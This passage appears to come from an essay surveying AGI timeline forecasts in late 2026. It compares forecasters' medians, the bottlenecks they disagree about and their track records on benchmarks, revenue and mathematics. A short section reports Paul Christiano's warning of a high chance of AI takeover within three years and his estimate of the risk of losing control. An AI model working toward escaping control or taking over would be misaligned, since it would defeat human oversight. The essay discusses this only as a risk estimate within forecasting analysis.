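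One Anthropic researcher told METR that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and get running, and that AI made it worth trying more of them. Others said they give an agent up to ten ideas at once to build and test, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

Patel's main argument is a comparison with mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI is automating proof, but there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this and replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either.

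Patel thinks this weakness matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred proofs. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use them without knowing why they work. Patel also expects many good ideas to be waiting for someone to combine them. The example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Others had already identified its main ingredient, and one AI researcher argues that somebody could have invented it two years earlier. A system that has read everything and never gets tired might find many such combinations.

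The comparison is weaker when it comes to the time and computing power that testing requires. A computer can check a formal proof with little of either, but finding out whether a training method works on a very large model can take weeks and a great many chips. AI could produce ten thousand plausible ideas when the company could test only a few hundred at full size. Some ideas can be tested on small models first, but not every method that works on a small model also works on a large one.

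A reader who uses AI at work all day told Patel that nothing of the kind was happening there. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models do lack basic learning abilities, and that it would be naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work. Patel's forecast doesn't require that, because Patel expects automated researchers to supply the missing abilities if AI becomes good enough at AI research in particular. An accountant's or lawyer's experience with today's AI is therefore not much evidence against Patel's date, though it would be strong evidence against the claim that AGI had already arrived.

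Kokotajlo holds a similar view. In his November discussion with Erdil, which Patel hosted, he said that limitations such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly once research was automated. He was less certain about the date than his reputation suggests, calling full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not" in 2027 and saying it might take until 2028 or 2029. In his introduction to the discussion, Patel wrote simply that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year.

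### Bottlenecks

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can improve itself very far through better software alone. In the scenario Kokotajlo thinks likely, a company has a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Better AI uses both more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and the cycle continues until the company has made perhaps ten years' progress in six months. This requires the gains to continue through many powers of ten. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

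If Erdil is right, AI will speed up research, but progress will still depend on how quickly companies can add chips and data. This helps explain how he can see a substantial chance of upheaval before 2029 and still have a median of 2040. If, for simplicity, we treat both numbers as referring to the same milestone, he would be giving about 20% to 2027 and 2028, or 10% a year, and another 30% to the twelve years from 2029 to 2040, or 2.5% a year. His most likely year would then be 2027 or 2028, much like Kokotajlo's. Grouping forecasters by mode would therefore put him in the short band and make the two men seem to agree.

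Erdil also expects a lot from AI in the near term. He thinks that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the main online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference in their probabilities was not huge, and that society needs a plan either way.

Tadepalli raises another possible bottleneck, the supply of chips for running experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training as the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks a larger supply of chips for experiments is a likely cause. If so, AI contributed less than METR estimated, and the acceleration would depend on Anthropic continuing to add chips. Outsiders can't check this, because the published version of METR's report leaves out the figures on Anthropic's most important research inputs, 凤凰网 notes.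 METR's staff saw internal figures and still guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which is a reason to prefer their explanation, though not a conclusive one.

Bottlenecks can also come after the technology exists. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. On their view its economic effects will take decades, because organisations have to redesign their work around it and people will rightly be slow to trust it with anything dangerous. This argument is strong for hospitals and law firms but weaker against a forecast of SAR, since an AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready.

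That leaves few people in the medium band. LeCun's forecast is two years old and vague, and Metaculus users left the band during 2026, when their median moved from 2033 to April 2030. Erdil entered the band after previously forecasting a later date. In 2025, his median for automating all remote work was 2045, twenty years away. His 2040 forecast is for full automation, which is at least as hard, so his timeline seems to have shortened by at least five years.

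### Why the large groups give later dates

The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to automate other work before their own. According to 80,000 Hours, their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job was 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043. The AI Futures Project now thinks AI will probably reach a harder milestone than that in 2027.

The researchers' answers don't fit together very well. As a group they gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but only a 10% chance that machines could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. A machine that can do every task can do that job too, so the two chances should be closer. Part of the difference arises because the HLMI date comes from a mean and the 10% is a median, and the rest may be another effect of naming an occupation in the question. The low numbers still matter, because anyone who thinks AI research will be among the last jobs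 to be automated has no reason to expect an intelligence explosion to bring the other dates forward.

Another reason to expect a long wait is that today's methods may not be enough. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most of the 475 respondents were academics.

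The question behind the 76% did not ask for a date, though commentators often cite the figure as evidence for long timelines. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one new idea might expect someone to have that idea next year. People also disagree about what counts as a current approach. Training models to reason at length before answering was new in 2024 and ordinary by 2026, so a respondent could have been right that the methods of early 2025 were insufficient, and the missing piece could have arrived since. The survey also doesn't directly contradict Patel or Kokotajlo, because they expect automated researchers to find the new methods. Their forecasts require current methods to produce a good automated AI researcher, which is less demanding than AGI, though many of the 76% would presumably doubt that current methods can do that either.

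LEAP's forecasts are more recent and harder to discount. Its experts and superforecasters answered in April and May 2026, after coding agents had become common and Anthropic had released Mythos. LEAP's strict definition of AGI partly explains why their dates are later, but it can hardly account for twenty years of difference. Most of the panel evidently did not believe in the spring that automated research would quickly lead to AI that could do every desk job. They had not seen METR's report, and nobody has yet published an AGI forecast from them that takes it into account.

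### Sceptics who give no date

Some of the best-known sceptics can't go in any band. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AGI is a milestone with a date, because they don't think any single level of ability would suddenly transform the economy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029. The bet rules out a confident forecast of AGI by then, but it is consistent with a median of 2032 or 2080, and it is too old to show what he thinks now.

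In *AI will not "launch" again*, Joanna Bryson (2026), who studies AI ethics and policy, rejects the usual framing. She wrote in September that AI would not "launch" in the next six months, and that one could say superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years that people have had writing. She considers elections, war, inequality and environmental damage the urgent problems, and "AI" a poor name for them. Her one dated prediction runs only to March 2027, so even someone who expects SAR later that year could accept it.

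Scepticism alone is not a reason to put such people in the long band, but leaving them out would be misleading, because a list of published dates suggests that everyone who has studied the question expects AGI by some year.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, warned in public lectures in November 2026 of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. This is a statement about risk and doesn't give his median date for superintelligence, although people may read it as a forecast of arrival by 2029.

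Christiano gave more detailed numbers on Patel's podcast, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. He puts the risk of losing control of AI over the same year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers skip precautions that would slow them down.

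A takeover requires both AI capable of taking over and a failure to control it. Mowshowitz summarises Christiano as giving a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Multiplying that by the one-third chance of superintelligence gives about 17% for the year, which fits "well above 10%". But a two-thirds chance of superintelligence and a 25% chance of disaster would also give 17%, so readers can't infer the date from the risk alone.

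Even the one-third chance doesn't determine Christiano's median. If the chance stayed at one in three each year, the total would reach 56% after two years, and the median would fall in 2028. But he might think that either AI research takes off very soon or some obstacle holds it up for a decade, in which case the median could be in the 2030s. He says a risk that used to be hypothetical is now severe over the next six to twelve months, which is enough to justify the precautions he wants, whatever his median is.

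### Who changed their minds

The forecasting company FutureSearch charted successive forecasts by the same individuals up to April 2026. It included people who had given at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty. Each person had to define AGI roughly as AI that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

In 2023 and 2024 all but a few of the forecasters moved their dates earlier. In 2025 most of those who changed their dates moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and Peter Wildeford. The Metaculus median also moved later. Only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

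The chart is only a rough guide. Its author had to decide whether a forecast of a superhuman coder was close enough to a forecast of AGI, rounded the dates of the forecasts to four points in time, and sometimes guessed at people's uncertainty. The chart also leaves out everyone who never published a second forecast, and people who have not changed their minds have less reason to publish one.

Forecasts moved to later dates in 2025 even though AI was improving faster than before. Greenblatt (2025) explains why in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer term. That was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. But Greenblatt had seen good arguments for much faster progress, such as a horizon of eight hours at 50% reliability by August, and that year's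 very large training runs had not produced any very large jumps. Forecasters who had allowed for such a jump had to lower the probability they gave it.

Lifland also had other reasons for changing his forecast. He moved his median for TED-AI from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, after corrections to his group's model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers. He moved it to 2035 in November because of early results from the group's new model.

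Some drift towards later dates is also normal. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, so the median is five years away. If a year passes without AGI, nine equally likely years remain, and the median date becomes half a year later, even though the forecaster has learned only that AGI hasn't arrived yet. Forecasts can't move earlier this way, so a move to an earlier date requires other news.

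FutureSearch took the repeated moves to earlier dates during 2026 as a reason to move earlier still. There is some logic in this, because a forecast should already include any change the forecaster expects. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 but expects, on average, to give a higher number next year, then 30% is too low. A long run of changes in one direction therefore suggests that people are reacting too slowly. But anyone who had followed this rule at the end of 2025 would have moved to later dates just before everyone else started moving to earlier ones.

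The AI Futures Project moved its timelines only slightly earlier in August, but its November change was far larger. In its *AI 2027* scenario, which it spent most of 2025 treating as too fast, AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast by about April 2027. METR's figures imply that this had already happened by November 2026, so Lifland and colleagues estimate that the world is five months ahead of the scenario on that measure.

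Patel's change and Christiano's warning followed within days, but they do not independently confirm the group's forecast. Patel relied partly on the same METR report and worked on significant parts of the essay with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Patel also had other reasons, especially the progress in mathematics.

Hassabis and the Metaculus users also moved their forecasts to earlier dates in 2026, Hassabis before METR published anything. Even the long band shifted a little. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters on LEAP's panel most often called AI a technology of the decade in the summer of 2025, and a technology of the century by the following spring.

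At least one person, Tadepalli, has moved back. Tadepalli first explained METR's report and largely endorsed its findings, then grew less comfortable with that position and subtitled the next post "people are updating too quickly". Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters should have moved months earlier, but he too worries that some have now gone too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

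## How accurate the forecasters have been so far

Nobody can score today's AGI forecasts yet. The only forecasts that have clearly failed are early ones, some of them from the field's founders. Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do". In *Computation* (1967), Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved "within a generation". The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), thought it "more probable than not" that by the end of the twentieth century someone would build a machine far cleverer than any person.

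Simon's and Minsky's forecasts were wrong. Good's is harder to score, because a forecaster who gives an event a 55% chance also gives a 45% chance that it won't happen. Judging forecasters who give probabilities requires many resolved questions, and the arrival of AGI is only one. People who check forecasters' records therefore use shorter-term predictions about test scores, company revenue and particular tasks.

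### Researchers' dates for particular tasks

*Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) graded the dates that AI Impacts' respondents had given for 32 narrower milestones. The 2016 respondents did well. They dated six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. The exception was the video game Angry Birds. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten its best human players by then.

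The 2022 respondents did much worse on the same list. Nine milestones came earlier than their median dates, and respondents had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. An AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but respondents expected that level of play in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey closed, although respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

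None of the 2022 forecasts turned out too early, but this means little. The earliest median date was 2024, so in 2023 a forecast could only have been proved too late. The eight milestones that arrived before the respondents' 10% dates are better evidence, because only about three of the 32 should have done so if those dates had been accurate.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. In 2016 they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, moderate ones five to ten and hard ones about fifty, and they gave similar waits in 2022. The median task date moved three years later in those six years, half the shift a constant wait would produce. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because a wait of six or seven years happened to end around the release of ChatGPT. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) doesn't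 fit the pattern, though, because it moved a year earlier over the same period.

Professional forecasters made similar mistakes. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in mid-2021. Superforecasters predicted the best scores AI would get a year later on two sets of exam questions. On MATH, which uses problems from contests for strong high-school students, they expected about 13% and the best model got 50%. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in many subjects, they expected 57% and the best model got 68%.

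Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, but his next forecasts, for July 2023, were good. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th.

### The tournament's first 38 answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives a fairer test, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, most of which had fixed deadlines. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI's results in tests and competitions, and both groups had thought those results unlikely. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

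| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Across all the resolved questions, which also covered weapons and energy, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

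The experts lost their lead partly because of their forecasts about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with the experts' median forecast of $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own subject, which would make their forecasts more accurate for AI than for carbon capture even if they knew no more than others about the future of either.

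Typical forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it was still no more accurate than extending the trend. This gives some support to modellers who extrapolate, at least over two or three years.

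### Forecasts for 2025

A group recruited mainly from people who follow AI closely did better. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the year-end values of several measures. Epoch AI scored the 421 responses.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
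| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was almost exact for two of the five tests, somewhat high for SWE-bench and too low for the other two. It was least accurate on Cybench. From the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch thinks some had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing scores that would make their models look dangerous.

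Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. The starting figure they saw was out of date, but correcting it to about $6.4 billion would not have been enough. Many said they were multiplying by two or three, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

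Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, far earlier than the AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Good scores from this group don't necessarily support early arrival dates, because Epoch found that respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison isn't strong, because hardly anyone in the survey expected HLMI very late.

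### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd covered a longer period, comparing several groups' forecasts with the previous eighteen months of AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever they predicted in six months would take six to eighteen would have been quite accurate.

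Todd also scored his own forecasts. He joined LEAP in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. This was higher than most panellists expected, but the score reached 94% by September. He also predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. These two forecasts were much too low, while the other three of his five formal forecasts were still within the ranges he had given.

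The misses happened partly because progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay fast, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early part of the curve, where scores keep doubling. After a score rises from 2% to 4%, the better guess for the next score is 8%, although it is natural to expect 6%.

AI Digest's readers forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Todd wrote months later and was more optimistic than most of his panel, yet he gave a lower figure for a date one year later. The two questions may have had different rules about which results counted. If the rules were the same, a self-selected group of enthusiasts forecast FrontierMath much better than a panel of eminent experts.

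Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, which may turn out to be too high.

Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person up to about three hours. Todd says a model first did this in April. The Forecasting Research Institute put the question to LEAP between 20 April and 11 May. When the survey opened, the longest published figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of about 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, so one model had nearly reached the panel's year-end forecasts before the survey closed. Todd had predicted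 six hours and seems to be on track.

Superforecasters sometimes expected faster progress than the other groups. When LEAP's members forecast when the first model would reach eight hours, the superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

Todd's comparison probably somewhat overstates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress, because he was writing in October. By then, AI could already have exceeded a forecast for December, but it was too early to tell whether it would fall short of one. This can't explain a score of 94% where Todd expected 32%, though. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

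### Famous problems in mathematics

In December 2024, AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, and this forecast is the largest error in Todd's comparison. An OpenAI system solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that a second followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many consider the most famous open problem in mathematics.

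A median date 29 years away makes success within two years very unlikely, though not impossible. If the researchers had thought the chance was the same every year, their median would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026.

Other groups also predicted far slower progress than occurred, though they were less wrong. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That question is easier because it counts help. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan by two Dutch mathematicians, describes both results as achieved with substantial AI help, so both would qualify. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, requiring that an AI work independently and that the solution appear in a peer-reviewed publication. Its 17 forecasters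 gave a median of December 2035. Because journals can take years to check a long proof, this question could remain open well after the mathematics is finished.

Todd had put the chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

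Some people had expected it even sooner. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with verdicts, includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but the first solution came only about nine months after that deadline. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the collection marks as mostly false.

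### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because its scenario includes figures for particular months. Its authors grade it by pace, where 1x means that events are happening on the scenario's schedule and 0.5x means that they are taking twice as long. In the scenario, a leading AI company's value rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, taking six months instead of two, which is a pace of about 0.33x.

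Most other measures were closer to the predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score then was only 74.5%.

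The time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error. Grouping the predictions by category gives an overall figure between 58% and 66%, while averaging them individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo think the grouped figure is the better guide.

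In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging, and used about 75% as its central figure. Part of the rise may have come about because the project stopped grading some old predictions, including its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had missed badly on SWE-bench. The project described this change as minor. Revenue was far ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, it put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

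The political predictions were less accurate. In the scenario, China has merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. The group was about right on China's technical position, predicting a gap of six months behind the best American models when the real gap was about seven. It said its biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, although it wondered whether it had chosen a poor survey to measure this.

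If the rest of the scenario unfolds at 75% of its original pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Both dates assume that the remaining stages will run at the same pace as the first, which Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted in February because they expected slower growth in computing power and staff. At 65% of the original pace, the scenario would reach automated coding in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Allowing for the expected slowdown moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

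AI's help with research is the most important measure for those later stages and the hardest to grade. In August the group graded its pace well below that of most other measures, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November Lifland and colleagues put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Research moving at a roughly steady pace could not have gone from far behind to ahead in three months, so at least one of the two grades is probably wrong.

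The authors grade their own forecasts, though they publish the individual results. Most of the authors had medians later than 2027, so a pace somewhat below 100% is about what they should have expected. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters can also be too certain or not certain enough. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) invited readers of his website to answer thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked them for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers.

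He could see that many forecasters were overconfident before any answers were known. One question asked how AI would rank against human contestants in a programming competition, on a scale from 0 to 100%, and people gave ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. If they were as accurate as they said, about 90% of the ranges would contain it. But no single value lies inside more than half of the ranges, so at most half can be right. Few people entered the full range of 0 to 100%, though anyone unsure could have done so.

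Carlini found the same overconfidence throughout the survey, among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and people who thought it was a fad. Some predicted that the highest value of a leading AI company would be between $300 billion and $500 billion, a very tight range for a volatile industry. Others were sure that AI would rank below the average contestant, though existing models had probably already passed that level at the time. When he published the results in February 2025, it was too early to score the forecasts.

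His respondents were volunteers who had perhaps half an hour for thirty questions, so specialists may do better. But the AI Futures Project's August model, even in its fastest version, gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's central estimate implied three months later. If people are this overconfident about the next two or three years, the ranges they publish for AGI are probably too narrow too, and AGI could arrive well before or well after them.

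### From test scores to arrival dates

People who forecast test scores accurately aren't necessarily good at forecasting when AI will replace researchers. RE-Bench is meant to measure AI research, but Epoch points out that its tasks give quick feedback, involve little parallel work, and use codebases far smaller than the millions of lines in a real company. A model can therefore do well on RE-Bench without being able to take over a researcher's job.

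Forecasters can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about the arrival date. Epoch gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagreed less about how fast scores would improve than about what the improvement meant for automation. If both had correctly forecast every score in 2025, the results would not have shown whose arrival date was better.

Patel has suggested that AI becomes more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the slower pace that people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the best evidence against this, because customers pay for usefulness and even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected only half the actual revenue. But companies can earn a lot from tools that help workers without replacing them, which fits the lack of a large effect on employment.

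The questions also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the four AI results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply those ratios, which would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But language models became much better at reasoning, and that one change improved all four. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

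Accuracy over short periods may not carry over to long ones either. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between the tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. This comparison is the nearest thing to a direct test, although the long-range estimates were of risk rather than arrival dates.

Company leaders' record is just as hard to extend to longer forecasts. Things they expected in six months have tended to take six to eighteen. This fits two rules equally well: predictions come true up to a year late, or they take up to three times as long as predicted. The rules give different ranges for longer forecasts. In January 2025, for example, Amodei forecast two or three years. Under the first rule, that means between January 2027 and January 2029. Under the second, the range runs to January 2034.

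Even so, repeated errors in the same direction are evidence of bias. Planned Obsolescence made this argument in 2023, after language models had surprised superforecasters and most researchers, and predicted that many experts would soon be surprised again. They were, first by the Olympiad gold medals and then by the Millennium problems. People who consistently underestimated AI in mathematics and programming should suspect that they are also underestimating it in AI research, which relies heavily on both. The argument is weaker for jobs that depend on robots or public trust, where forecasters have often been about right or too optimistic.

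The record doesn't show how much to correct the experts' forecasts. Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close in about a quarter of the time he allowed. Shortening the LEAP experts' 24-year wait for AGI by the same factor would move their date from 2050 to 2032. But AI Digest's readers forecast the same benchmark a few months before Todd, and their forecast needed no correction.

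## Whether the three groups help compare forecasts

Since nobody can yet score the AGI forecasts, sorting them into short, medium and long is useful as a quick way to summarize them. Of the fourteen forecasts in the table for late 2026, seven are short, two are medium and four are long. Paul Christiano's can't be sorted because it has no median. From these counts alone, a reader can tell that informed people disagree widely and that few of them hold a middle position.

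The bands also roughly match the time that different preparations take. In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. A new research field takes longer. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. Someone sure that AGI will arrive within three years has little reason to start either project.

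RAND links dates to policies in much the same way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. It pairs expecting AGI around 2030 with urgent investment in safety, and expecting it in the 2050s or later with a warning about the costs of preparing too much. RAND also describes war games from 2024 in which the players' recommendations varied dramatically with how much time they thought they had. The recommendations also varied with how the players defined AGI, which the three groups don't take into account.

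### Re-sorting the same forecasts

If the bands reflected real differences between the forecasts, small changes to the sorting rule would leave most forecasts in the same band. The usual rule sorts forecasts by their median, with boundaries at 5 and 15 years. The table below shows the effect of changing one part of this rule at a time. The middle column gives the number of forecasts with enough information to test each change.

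| Change to the rule | Forecasts tested | Forecasts that change band |
|---|---|---|
| Short ends at 3 years | 13 | 2 |
| Short ends at 10 years | 13 | 1 |
| Long begins after 10 years | 13 | 1 |
| Long begins after 20 years | 13 | 0 |
| Short ends at 20 years and long begins after 30, as before ChatGPT | 13 | 5 |
| 10% date instead of the median | 11 | 4 |
| Another milestone that the same people forecast | 6 | 2 |

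The exact cut-offs currently have little effect on how the forecasts are grouped. Seven forecasts are no more than four years away and four are more than twenty, so moving a boundary between those points could regroup only Yann LeCun's and Ege Erdil's. This is partly luck, because in late 2025 the Metaculus median was eight years away and Eli Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was six and a half. Moving the first boundary from five years to ten would then have put both in the short band.

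Switching to the 10% date changes the groups far more. The seven short forecasts stay short, because a 10% date comes before a median. Of the other six, four move to a shorter band. One is Erdil's, if his 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 counts towards full automation. Another is the LEAP experts', whose 25% date of 2039 is already only 13 years away. The other two that move are the AI researchers' forecasts from 2023. The forecasts from LeCun and the LEAP superforecasters stay where they are only because neither has published a 10% date. One of these is the only forecast left in the long band.

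In the 2023 survey, the 10% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2027, four years away, and the 50% date was 2047, 24 years away. These dates fall in different bands, so anyone can call the forecast short or long by choosing which one to quote. The 50% date for full automation of labour (FAOL), 2116, is in the same band as the 50% date for HLMI, although the two are 69 years apart and someone planning a pension system would treat them very differently.

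The order of two forecasters can change with the probability used to compare them. A reader of the Forethought essay looked up the AI Futures Project's ranges for superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 for a 10% chance to 2195 for a 90% chance, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. Kokotajlo usually expects AI sooner than Lifland, but his 90% date is thirty years later. Both forecasts would move from the short group to the long group if they were sorted by the 90% date instead of the 10% date.

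The effect of the choice of milestone is harder to test, because few forecasters give dates for more than one. Six entries in the table come from groups that do. The two LEAP entries move from the long group to the short group if we replace AGI with the first AI that can do eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability, for which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave medians of 2028 and 2030. We would expect this, because the software milestone is much easier to reach.

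Two forecasts from April 2026 make a fairer test, because the milestones are closer together. The AI Futures Project gave Lifland's median as mid-2030 for the Automated Coder, which falls in the short group, and roughly mid-2033 for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which falls in the medium group. Ryan Greenblatt was in a similar position. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's update, he gave early 2031 as his median for fully automating AI research, just inside the five-year limit, and said his date for TED-AI was later than Lifland's. He had first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, but withdrew this after looking at his numbers more carefully. He also said his views weren't very stable, so it isn't meaningful whether such a forecast falls a few months before or after a boundary.

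### One view of the technology, four dates

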